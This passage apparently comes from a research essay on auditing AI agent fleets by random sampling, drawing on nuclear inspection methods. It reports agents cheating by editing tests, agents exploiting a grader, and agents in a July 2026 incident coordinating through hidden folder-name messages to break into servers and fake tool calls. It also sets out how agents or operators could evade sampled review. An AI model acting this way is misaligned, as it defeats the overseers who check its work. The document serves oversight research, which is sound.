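The basic game also leaves out concealment. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) models an agent that can hide misconduct and alter records. It finds that stronger auditing deters some violations but makes the remaining ones better hidden.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. The penalty is 20 units, and the gain from a violation varies from task to task. Reviewers recognize 80 percent of open violations but only 20 percent of hidden ones, and hiding a violation costs the agent 0.3 units of effort. An open violation then costs the agent 16 units times the review rate, on average, and a hidden one costs 0.3 plus four units times the rate. A violator chooses the cheaper option:

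| Review rate | Gain above which a violation pays | Do violators hide it? | Chance of catching each violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.16 | No | 0.8% |
| 2% | 0.32 | No | 1.6% |
| 5% | 0.50 | Yes | 1.0% |
| 10% | 0.70 | Yes | 2.0% |

Raising the review rate from 2 to 5 percent deters violations that would gain between 0.32 and 0.5 units. But the company becomes less likely to catch each remaining violation, even though it does two and a half times as many reviews.

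A large enough penalty could make up for rare reviews. A person's penalty cannot exceed what that person has to lose, but Gans and Holden point out that an AI provider writes the training objective and can make the penalty as large as it likes. If the penalty in the example were 1,000 units and the review rate were 1 percent, an agent would lose 2.3 units on average from even a hidden violation.

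Gans and Holden conclude that rare audits can deter every type of agent if evidence survives attempts to conceal it and agents cannot learn in advance which sessions the auditor will choose. If either condition fails, a larger penalty may achieve nothing. An agent that could erase all the evidence for 0.3 units would do so whenever a violation gained it more than that. An agent that knew which sessions the company would review could commit violations in the others without risk. Where agents can erase evidence, the company has to make concealment harder or reduce the gain from a violation, for example by giving agents credit for stopping.

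Gans and Holden apply this to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The agents' task was to exploit particular security flaws and submit the secret strings they found. Many obtained the strings by unauthorized means but kept attacking other systems. The published description of the test had led them to expect a check on how they had obtained the strings, and they responded largely by looking for ways to defeat it. OpenAI's grader made no such check.

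### Penalties during training

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether audits can improve a model through training. In their theoretical model, a *solver* produces an answer and an *auditor* decides whether to check it. The equilibrium resembles that of the basic game. The audit rate equals the solver's gain from misbehaving divided by the difference in reward between passing and failing an audit, and the rate of misbehavior depends on the auditor's costs and rewards. Heavier penalties can therefore reduce the auditor's incentive to check. Models in training don't generally settle at this equilibrium, so Agarwal and colleagues used a controller that kept adjusting the rewards.

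The experiment used a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, trained as both solver and auditor. The solver either wrote a program or declined the problem. The auditor saw each program and either let it pass or wrote a test meant to expose a bug. The controller chose among eight sets of rewards according to results on separate problems.

The solver submitted a wrong program for 29 percent of problems, down from 62 percent, compared with 60 percent for the best of the main alternatives. On another set of problems, the share was 57 percent, compared with 84 percent for a solver trained with fixed rewards for right and wrong answers. But the new solver declined many more of those problems and solved fewer overall. In another variant, which trained the solver alone and rewarded it for declining, the solver came to decline almost every problem. Very large penalties could cause a similar problem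 in an agent fleet, since agents penalized after false alarms would learn to avoid honest work that looks suspicious.

The results come from one training run per method. The auditor examined every program, so the results do not show whether rare random reviews would be enough. Training took 12,000 steps, divided between the two roles, and a company that confirms a few dozen violations a week would have far less material to train on.

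### A warning and a rule

Companies can also tell agents that someone will check their work. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, tested this with 20 small programming tasks that no agent could complete honestly. Each task had a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. They told agents to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. An agent cheated if it edited the tests or changed its program to satisfy the faulty one.

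In half the runs, the instructions added that a human auditor would review every file change afterwards. A later set of runs replaced this warning with an instruction to follow the specification if a test contradicted it, leave the test failing and report the conflict. The agent was told that this was an acceptable outcome.

| Model | Cheated without warning | Cheated with warning | Cheated with the rule |
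|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% | 0% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 43% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Of the five models in the original plan, only GPT-5.6 responded clearly to the warning, and it still cheated in three-quarters of the runs. Kimi K3, which Ozer and Nti added later along with Gemini, responded more strongly. For the original five combined, the warning's effect was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, so the differences between models are exploratory.

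The warning did change some agents' reasoning. The share of cheating runs that included reasoning about detection rose from 18 to 53 percent for DeepSeek and from 17 to 62 percent for Qwen, but neither model cheated less. One Qwen agent edited a faulty test and reasoned that "a human auditor should understand that the fix was necessary". The agents could not alter the logs, so the experiment could not show whether a warning would encourage tampering. Ozer and Nti note that investigators found faked tool calls in about 7 percent of transcripts in the Hugging Face incident.

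The rule eliminated cheating in all 280 runs, but besides prohibiting cheating, it specified which of two conflicting instructions took priority and stated that agents could report failure. In the inspection game, this corresponds to removing most of the gain from cheating, much as Gans and Holden's credit for stopping does.

Agents do break rules they know about. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) examined 6,743 cases in which an agent violated a regulation by recommending an uncertified supplier. In 96 percent of them, the agent mentioned the regulation in its reasoning. In the other 4 percent, about 270 cases, someone who read only the reasoning would have seen no sign of the violation.

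A warning may also encourage agents to report problems. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) told agents that a human auditor reviewed their group chat, and the number of posts about the agents' own tasks doubled. Most of these posts pointed out a faulty test. The agents may have seen the auditor as someone to report problems to. They also cheated slightly less, though that comparison was exploratory.

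### What a plan can assume

Given this evidence, a company should calculate its sample sizes as if reviews deterred no agents. If it expected deterrence and halved the 2,066 weekly reviews in stratum A, but there were still 100 violations, its chance of finding at least one would fall from 95 to 77 percent. The company can expect some deterrence from contracts with developers and rules for its own staff, because developers and staff stand to lose money or jobs, but this does not justify fewer reviews of what the agents do.

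The company may also need more reviews after it announces them. If agents responded by hiding violations and reviewers' sensitivity fell from 0.8 to 0.4, strata A and B would need twice as many reviews.

A company can measure deterrence in its own fleet by warning a randomly chosen half of the agents about review, then reviewing equal random samples of sessions from both halves. If the warning cut violations from 2 percent of sessions to 1 percent, about 2,300 reviews in each half would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Detecting a fall from 0.1 to 0.05 percent would take about 47,000 reviews in each half. Even a clear fall could mean agents were hiding violations better, so the company should also compare the two halves' money and token accounts.

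### Drawing the sample after the work is done

A company could instead test agents with invented tasks before giving them real ones, but agents may recognize the tests, and Anthropic cautions that a model may behave differently when it does. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) argues that testers have to allow for such strategic behavior.

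One response is to make tests indistinguishable from real work. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) considers someone who cannot punish an AI system or restrict what it does, but can hide whether a task is real and prevent the system from remembering earlier tasks. The paper shows that, with enough tests, this person can screen out a misaligned system or discipline its behavior as thoroughly as desired.

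Suppose an AI system faces nine tests followed by one real task, and its owner withdraws it after any violation. If the system can't tell the tests from the real task, it has to commit a violation with the same probability q in each. The chance that it passes all nine tests and then does harm is (1 − q)^9 × q, which is never more than 3.9 percent. With 99 tests, the limit is 0.37 percent. But if the system can recognize the real task, it can behave well in every test and then do harm with certainty.

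Sampling completed work means reviewing real sessions, so there is no need to build tests that agents would mistake for real work. If a model committed violations in one real session in 1,000 but never in a test it recognized, 10,000 such tests would reveal no violations, while a random sample of 10,000 completed sessions would include ten sessions with violations on average. An agent that wrongly suspected real work was a test might behave better, which would also benefit the company.

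Drawing the sample afterwards also meets one of Gans and Holden's conditions. The company can announce the review rate in advance, but the agent can't find a list of chosen sessions while it is working because none exists yet. The draw must be unpredictable, and the records must be out of the agent's reach before the draw. For agents that run for weeks, the company can draw from completed days.

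## What changes when the agents are copies of one model?

Even if a company keeps agents from learning which sessions reviewers will read, many agents may still misbehave in the same way at the same time. The risk is greater when they are copies of one model, with the same training and often the same instructions. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) treats it as established that agents with a shared base model may fail together. Violations concentrated in a few agents do little damage to a plan that samples sessions, but violations that start in many agents at once after a long clean period are much harder to plan for.

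### When a few agents commit all the violations

The sample-size formula holds even if violations are not independent or evenly spread, as long as reviewers draw sessions at random. In stratum A of the invented fleet, 3,500 agents complete 70,000 sessions a week. Suppose five agents commit all 100 violations, 20 each. A random sample of 2,066 sessions still has a 95 percent chance of including at least one violation, because every session is equally likely to be selected, whichever agent ran it.

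With the same effort, the company could instead pick 103 agents and read everything they did. Reviewers would then find a violation only if the sample included at least one of the five violating agents among the 3,500, and the chance of that is 1 − (1 − 103/3,500)^5, or 14 percent. They would find about three violations a week on average with either method, but with the whole-agent sample they would typically find 20 in one week out of seven and none in the others. To have a 95 percent chance of finding a violation, they would have to read all 31,560 sessions of 1,578 agents.

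A better alternative is to read one random session from each of 2,066 agents:

| How the 100 violations are arranged | 2,066 random sessions | Every session of 103 agents | One session from each of 2,066 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 agents with 1 each | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 20 agents with 5 each | 95% | 45% | 96% |
| 5 agents with 20 each | 95% | 14% | 99% |

Spreading the reviews across agents helps because a second discovery in the same agent does not raise the chance of at least one discovery. In stratum B, the plan requires 6,731 reviews of 1,300 agents, which is five or six sessions per agent if the reviews are spread evenly.

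### How certain is an estimated rate?

Bunching also affects estimates of how common a behavior is. Suppose reviewers read m sessions from each agent they pick. Let σ² be the variance of a single session's result and ρ the correlation between two sessions of the same agent. The sum of the m results has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of their average, (σ²/m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ). Independent sessions would give σ²/m, so bunching multiplies the variance by

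design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 sessions per agent and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9. Reading 2,060 sessions from 103 agents gives as much information as reading 710 independent sessions. If 2 percent of the sessions contained an overstated success, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from 1.0 to 3.0 percent, instead of the 1.4 to 2.6 percent expected if all 2,060 sessions were independent.

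Dividing the sample size by the design effect before applying the detection formula can badly underestimate the chance of finding a violation. Suppose two agents commit 20 violations each and 60 others commit one each. The design effect is about 8.6, which would reduce 2,060 sessions to 240, giving a calculated chance of 29 percent. The true chance is about 85 percent, because any of 62 agents would reveal a violation. The two worst agents account for most of the uncertainty in the estimated rate, but the chance of detection depends on how many agents have at least one violation.

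Sessions run by copies of one model may also be correlated across agents. If any two sessions in the same week had a correlation ρ of 0.01, m would be the size of the whole sample. For estimating the model's long-run rate of violations, 2,066 sessions would then give as much information as 95 independent ones, and all 70,000 would give as much as 100. Reading more sessions from that week could not raise this number above 1/ρ. Reviewers who read every session could count that week's violations exactly but would still know little about how many to expect the next week.

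Even a correct figure for ρ can understate the risk that many agents fail at once, because ρ only measures correlation between pairs. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models on 330 math problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2 percent. A statistical model fitted to the average rate at which pairs failed together predicted 2.6 percent. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 17 problems, but a second, harder set of math problems also showed more failures shared by all the models than predicted. Copies of a single model probably have more weaknesses in common than these 67 different models do.

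### A trigger that all the copies share

Every copy of a model may behave well during an inspection, then commit a violation after it meets a certain input or receives a software update. A random sample taken before then would not reveal that violation. Sampling suits nuclear inspections better because any dummy fuel assemblies are already in the storeroom when the inspector arrives, and a genuine assembly does not become a dummy because of a date or a message.

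*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compared how often agents failed with and without particular hazards in their surroundings, averaged over 16 models:

| Failure | No hazard | With the matching hazard | With several hazards together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking a limit on the agent's authority | 0% | 43.1% | 36.5% |
| Following planted instructions | 0% | 11.1% | 10.1% |
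| Writing outside a set boundary | 0.5% | 24.5% | 17.9% |
| Mishandling a software fault | 0% | 49.7% | 48.9% |

Some of the zeros are unavoidable, since an agent can't mishandle a fault that never occurs. Reviewers could therefore read any number of ordinary sessions without learning how the agent would respond to a fault. Testing one hazard at a time would not be enough either, because about 19 percent of the failures with several hazards together appeared in none of the matching single-hazard runs.

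Suppose a situation that tests an agent's authority arises in one session in 1,000, and the agent breaks its limits in 43 percent of those sessions. A random sample would need about 7,000 sessions for a 95 percent chance of including a violation. If software could pick out the sessions with that situation, a random sample of six of them would be enough.

Some triggers affect the whole fleet for a week and then disappear. For these, the number of clean weeks matters more than the number of sessions reviewed. After 52 clean weeks, a company could be 95 percent confident only that the chance of a bad week was below 5.6 percent, or about one week in 18. Even that assumes the weeks were alike and the reviewers would have recognized a bad one.

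Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes two ways copies can go wrong together. One agent can pass an idea or method to others, or many agents can encounter the same thing in a shared environment, such as a code repository. Both happened in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

### Twelve hundred agents on one message board

According to METR, the creators of the cybersecurity test estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs can't be exploited through the flaw that the agents had to use. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They could reach only a few services, including a store of software packages that they all used. On July 8, an agent stuck on an impossible task realized that it could create folders there and put messages in the folder names, and it used its first message to ask for ideas.

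Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and by July 13 about 1,200 agents had taken part. Some became coordinators and assigned work to others. When an experiment was likely to ruin the task of the agent that ran it, the coordinators recruited agents that had little of their budget left. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

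On July 11, one agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack then rose from about 20 percent to more than 90 percent, and about 700 agents took part in total. Of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours, over 90 percent joined, though some may have joined only briefly.

METR had AI analysts classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak. The analysts classified 97 as seeking information about the program that would score their work, 25 as following an assignment from another agent, and 21 as trying to help their peers. Agents could have more than one motive, and METR did not have time to check the classifications closely. Many agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. METR describes one that called it malicious and did not join.

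A sampling plan would have found this behavior easily at its height. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 50,000, a random sample of 125 transcripts would have had a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the 1,200 agents that used the board. Three hours after the first message, when 53 agents were posting, a 95 percent chance of including one of them would have required about 2,750 transcripts. The board did not exist on July 7, so a sample of any size that day would have found no agents using it.

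### Sampling conditions and versions

Because most of the agents on the board joined the attack, a company that knew the trigger would need very few tests. If 90 percent of copies misbehave in a certain situation, putting three of them into a safe imitation of it gives a 99.9 percent chance that at least one will misbehave, provided they respond independently and don't recognize the test. Thinking of the situation beforehand is harder. A company can start by sorting completed sessions by condition, such as blocked tasks, software faults and outside instructions, and reading some from each group every week. It should also read a random sample of the rest, because the next trigger may not be one of those conditions.

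A new version of the model needs its own sample. Suppose a tenth of the agents in stratum A receive an update. The usual 2,066 reviews would include about 207 of the new version's 7,000 weekly sessions. If none of the 207 contained a violation, the new version's violation rate could still be as high as 1.4 percent. At that rate, updating every agent in the stratum would lead to about 1,000 violations a week, ten times the goal quantity. Meeting the goal across the full stratum requires a rate below one in 700. To be 95 percent confident that the new version met that limit, reviewers would have to read 1,813 of its 7,000 sessions. Years of clean samples from the old version would not reduce this number unless the company could show that the update left the relevant behavior unchanged.

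Replacing the model does not remove what earlier copies left behind. In its technical report, OpenAI traces the first notes between agents to May, when an agent needed a file it could not reach and left a request in the package store. On July 6, OpenAI switched to an empty store, which erased the messages. Two days later, agents that had trained while the earlier message board existed found a new way to build one. On July 19, agents running a different internal model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in the store, and used them to regain administrator access. A company that restarts its count after an update should also clear or inspect any storage that the old and new versions share.

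### When no single agent is at fault

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied cooperative teams that had no message board to hide and no test to cheat on. In one task, the agents built a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. Either one agent worked alone, or a manager divided the job among eight programmers, all copies of the same model.

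With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than that of the program built by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and five points or less with two less capable models. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at three points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. Therefore, neither a test of a single agent nor a test of the team on another task predicts how a team of the same agents will behave.

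Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. They had an AI model check each run's transcripts for whether any agent tested the finished program, whether any noticed harm to patients, and whether any tried to fix it. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Adjusting for these three behaviors cut the difference to four points, which was no longer statistically significant. In the news task, the behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

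A regression cannot prove the cause, but the remedies that worked support this explanation. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any agent's work, and to have the manager write a safety specification first. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. All the models came from Anthropic, so teams of other models may behave differently.

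A reviewer who read such a team's nine sessions one by one might find no violation in any. Each programmer finished its own part, as instructed, and the harm arose because nobody tested the whole product. To detect this, the company has to treat the team's task as the item it samples, examine the finished product and check whether anyone took responsibility for it.

### Messages, shared files and groups

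Agents can also split a violation among themselves. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used Claude to break an espionage campaign into harmless-looking pieces and give each piece to a different copy. Anderson cites this as evidence that a group can be dangerous even when each of its members appears safe.

Random sampling of sessions is very weak against this. In stratum A, reviewers read about 3 percent of sessions, so the chance that they read both halves of a violation split between two sessions is 3 percent of 3 percent, or about 0.09 percent. With 100 such pairs in a week, they would have only an 8 percent chance of reading both halves of any pair. The company has two ways to improve on this:

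| What reviewers read | Sessions read | Chance of reading both halves of at least one of 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2,066 random sessions | 2,066 | 8% |
| 1,033 random pairs of linked sessions | 2,066 | 95% |
| 2,066 random sessions, plus the session linked to each | Up to 4,132 | 99.7% |

The table assumes that every session has exactly one partner and that the logs identify it. Reading linked sessions together helps here because a violation may be split between them, in which case reading one session reveals only half of it. When each session contains a complete violation, a second reading from the same group adds little, which is why reading all of one agent's sessions was wasteful earlier. A plan therefore needs both a broad sample of single sessions and a smaller sample of whole groups.

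Shared files can be even more revealing. Clark's *Import AI 472* describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind had 100 copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro work on 71 math problems with a shared library of accepted solutions. skybrian's *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms* quotes DeepMind's explanation that the agents began cheating when they reached harder problems. After they had correctly solved 37, one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. The method for exploiting it spread through the library, and within 27 minutes the agents had "solved" the other 34.

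Only 14 of the 100 agents cheated, so a reviewer would have needed to read the records of 20 random agents for a 95 percent chance of including a cheater. If all 34 late solutions were fake, checking five random solutions in the library would have given a slightly better chance of finding a fake. The experiment was run only once, and The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes it as a case study rather than a benchmark, so the proportions could easily differ elsewhere.

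The company could also search for suspicious patterns across agents. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes how regulators use statistical screens for signs of price-fixing, such as companies taking turns winning contracts, and then audit the suspects in depth. These screens need some adapting for copies of one model. Similar bids from rival companies are suspicious because the companies should have decided separately, but two copies with the same task may produce nearly identical work without any contact. Better warning signs would be contacts that the task did not require, such as a blocked agent suddenly succeeding after it opens a file written by another.

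Idowu and colleagues also propose rewarding agents that report collusion. In DeepMind's experiment, 24 agents objected to the cheating without such a reward. Some filed complaints, but nobody was monitoring the complaint channel during the run. A company should read such reports promptly, but a lack of reports is weak evidence that the agents are behaving properly. Anderson knew of no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the Hugging Face attack.

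The reviewers may also be copies of the same model as the agents. METR's AI analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the analysts had deliberately misled it. Anderson recommends monitors from a different family of models. That should help, but *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than by chance. The company should still test for shared mistakes and have people read part of the random sample.

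Finding a joint violation may not reveal which agent started it. Idowu and colleagues call this the attribution problem, and add that a developer can copy or slightly modify a penalized agent at almost no cost. When the agents are copies of one model, removing the one a reviewer caught leaves thousands of others that might do the same. The company has to look for the condition that triggered the violation, check other sessions in which that condition occurred, and if necessary pause every copy exposed to it.

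## How can an auditor know that the list of agents and their records are complete?

To pause every copy of a model, a company has to know where all the copies are. Sampling can't reveal unlisted copies, because reviewers can draw only from listed sessions. An agent missing from the list has no chance of being reviewed, however large the sample. Nuclear inspectors had a similar blind spot until 1991, when they discovered that Iraq had hidden a large weapons program from them.

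### Correct and complete declarations

A state's declaration is *correct* if the listed material is where the state says it is, in the stated amounts. It is *complete* if the state has listed everything it should have. Sampling plans and material balances test whether a declaration is correct. They reveal little about whether it is complete, because an inspector can't pick a container that is missing from the inventory list, and material that was never recorded doesn't cause a discrepancy in the balance.

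Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly checked the reactor fuel it declared at Tuwaitha, its main nuclear research center. They reported no diversion. After the Gulf War, the United Nations gave inspectors much wider powers, and in 1991 they found that Iraq had been secretly working for years to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings outside the routine inspections. Checking every piece of declared fuel instead of a sample would not have exposed this work, because it used other uranium. In August 1991, the Security Council demanded "full, final and complete disclosure" of Iraq's weapons programs.

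The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary model agreement that its board approved in 1997. States that accept it must declare much more, including their uranium mines, their factories for enrichment equipment and every building on their nuclear sites. Inspectors can visit these places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for dust, since enrichment leaves traces of uranium that are hard to remove completely. They can also compare the declaration with satellite images and trade records. This work has no sample size or detection probability. Under the protocol, the IAEA must not verify the extra declarations mechanically, so inspectors look for inconsistencies between sources and follow them up.

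### What a sample can't reach

An agent can be missing from a company's list for ordinary reasons. An engineer may use a personal account to run one on a laptop, a team may forget to switch off an old test system, or a listed agent may start another one to help with its task.

Suppose the invented fleet's list contains only 80 percent of its sessions, and the company reviews enough of the listed sessions to have a 95 percent chance of detecting the goal quantity of 100 harm units. A single violation in stratum C, where agents can move money, has a 95 percent chance of being found if its session is on the list and no chance if it isn't. If the violation is equally likely to be in any session, the overall chance of finding it is 0.8 × 0.95, or 76 percent.

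When many smaller violations add up to the goal quantity, the result depends on how much of the harm is off the list. By the rule for several strata, the chance of missing every violation is 0.05 raised to the power of the share that is on the list:

| Share of the harm in unlisted sessions | Chance of finding at least one violation |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| 20% | 91% |
| 50% | 78% |
| 80% | 45% |
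| All | 0% |

The 91 percent figure holds only if violations are as common in unlisted sessions as in listed ones. Unlisted agents often have unusual setups with fewer controls, and an agent trying to avoid review would do best to work in unlisted sessions. Even if reviewers read every listed session and found nothing, all 800 unlisted sessions in stratum C could be violations, which would do 80,000 units of harm, 800 times the goal quantity.

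*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), published by METR, estimated that 75 to 94 percent of agent traffic from OpenAI's strongest models was eligible for monitoring in July. The METR figure for the company's internal Codex agents was 99.2 percent, according to *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026). In March, according to IT Brief UK, OpenAI had put the share of traffic outside its monitoring at less than 0.1 percent, mainly in bespoke or local setups. These estimates don't necessarily conflict, because they cover different kinds of traffic at different times. But a coverage percentage depends on what the company counts as the total, and that total has to come from a source other than the monitoring system, which can count only the traffic that reaches it.

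### Looking for agents that nobody listed

To learn whether a list of sessions is complete, an auditor has to start from another record, such as the model provider's bill, and check that each item in that record appears on the list. Financial auditors do the same when they trace suppliers' invoices to a company's books to find unrecorded debts. Starting from the list and looking for each session's transcript shows only whether the listed sessions exist.

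A company should compare the entire bill with the list, since software can match millions of records quickly, and save sampling for the transcripts, which someone has to read. If an auditor instead picked 300 billed requests at random and found all of them on the list, the rule of three would put the missing share below 1 percent. But in stratum C, 1 percent of the requests could make up 40 whole sessions, and one violation there is enough to reach the goal quantity.

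Other records can reveal agents that never appear on the bill:

| Record | Sign of an unlisted agent | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider's bill | Charges that match no listed session | Models on the company's own computers, personal accounts |
| Network logs | An unlisted machine contacting a model provider | Agents outside the company's network |
| Credential records | A key in use that belongs to no listed agent | An agent using an employee's login |
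| Computing records | Processors running without a listed task | Unlisted work inside a listed task |
| Staff interviews and reports | An agent that colleagues know about | An agent that nobody knows about |

An auditor can also use two independent records to estimate how many sessions are missing from both. Suppose the list for stratum C has 3,600 sessions and the network logs show 3,000, of which 2,700, or 90 percent, are also on the list. If the list includes 90 percent of all sessions too, the true total is 3,600/0.9, or 4,000. The two records together contain 3,900, so about 100 sessions are in neither. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking some and counting how many marked fish are in a later catch. The method assumes that a session missing from one record is no more likely than others to be missing from the other. An agent on an engineer's home computer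 would probably be missing from both, so the company should treat 100 as a minimum.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) applies the distinction between correct and complete declarations to treaties on AI. Verifiers would check that each state's declared uses of AI chips follow the rules and that it has no undeclared uses, in known or hidden data centers. Evidence could come from security features in the chips, devices that intercept data between chips, power sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical methods until research makes substantial progress, while whistleblower programs and interviews need relatively little preparation.

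Their proposals concern thousands of chips running for months. A single unlisted agent would be too small to notice in a data center's power use, so a company needs the finer detail in bills and login records. It can still divide the search in the same way, first accounting for all activity on its known accounts and machines and then looking for ones it doesn't know about.

### Evidence that an auditor can trust

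A complete list is of little use if someone can change the records or influence the sample. The evidence has to survive attempts to conceal it, as in Gans and Holden's case for rare audits. It is safest for a separate system to log messages as they pass between the agent, the model and its tools, and to store the log where the agent cannot access it.

The company can also make later changes visible by giving each log entry a *hash*, a short code that a program computes from the entry's text and the previous entry's hash. If someone changed one word in Monday's log, every later hash would change. An auditor who received the latest hash every evening would notice if an agent or a manager had rewritten earlier entries. Hashes protect only what the system logged, so the company still needs the bills and network records to find sessions that were never logged.

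The auditor, not the operator, has to choose which sessions to read. OpenAI selected the transcripts for METR's Hugging Face investigation, and its selection was suitable for reconstructing an attack but could not show what else had happened. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) adds that the investigators could not directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

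Even when the auditor chooses the sample, a dishonest operator can hide violations by reporting the transcripts that contain them as lost or corrupted. If stratum A, the read-only agents, had 100 violations in a week, the planned 2,066 reviews would include about three of them on average. The operator could make that sample look clean by withholding only three transcripts, about one in 700 of those sampled. The auditor should therefore investigate every missing transcript as a possible violation, not simply replace it with another session.

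Finally, others should be able to check later that the draw was random. The company can freeze its list of completed sessions and give the auditor a hash of it. Both then wait for a random number that neither controls, such as one that a public service broadcasts at regular intervals. A program hashes this number together with each session's identifier and selects the 2,066 sessions with the lowest hashes. Anyone who has the list and the number can repeat the calculation.

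The order of these steps matters because an operator who knew the random number before freezing the list could see which violations the program would select and give those sessions new identifiers. Stratum A would have about three such sessions, and each new identifier would have a 97 percent chance of escaping selection. An operator who could choose the random number would have to try about 20, on average, to find one that left all 100 violations out of the sample.

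### What companies publish

A company's customers and regulators usually can't run these checks themselves, so they depend on what the company publishes. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a fellowship report from the AI governance research organization GovAI, concludes that outsiders can't judge how well this monitoring works. It identifies only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that have published anything about such monitoring.

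Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag *synthetic attacks*, which are transcripts written to contain harmful actions. However, a later filter can discard a flagged transcript before a person sees it. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had flagged independently, but like a test on recorded incidents, this leaves out whatever nobody noticed. GovAI recommends that companies make their synthetic attacks resemble real ones and publish four figures:

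- the fraction of model outputs that they monitor, for each type of deployment
- the fraction of synthetic attacks that reach human reviewers
- the fraction of those that the reviewers escalate
- the time between an attack and its detection

Multiplying the three fractions gives the share of attacks the company catches. If a company monitored 80 percent of its outputs, 90 percent of the attacks in those outputs reached a person, and that person escalated 90 percent of them, the company would catch about 65 percent of attacks. This assumes that attacks are as common in monitored outputs as in the rest. Although the recommendations do not mention it, a company with a sampling plan should also publish how many randomly chosen unflagged sessions people review and what they find.

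Some of this information may become public. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how well the company oversees its agents' actions and says that outside evaluators will monitor such figures.

### Access for outside auditors

To compare a session list with bills, network logs and credentials, an auditor needs access to the company's internal systems. Charnock and colleagues call for *embedded assessments*, in which independent evaluators work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. They recommend that evaluators work continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and get any information they request unless the company has a specific reason to refuse. They also discuss unannounced assessments, which would make it harder for a company to alter its list beforehand.

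Companies have begun to give outside evaluators internal access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Access to a model does not by itself show whether a list of its sessions is complete. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was getting employee-like access.

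METR published its own terms for such work the same month. These terms let a company remove confidential information from a report, but METR can disclose the removal and whether the findings depended heavily on the missing material. METR soon used this right in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

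By contrast, Anthropic redacted nothing from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but the reviewers had worked only from the company's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. When evaluators see more, the public may therefore see a smaller part of the evidence and have to rely more on the evaluators' judgment.

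That makes the evaluators' independence more important. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators keep full editorial control, that AI companies neither own nor govern them, and that no payment depend on their findings.

#### Testing a company's claims

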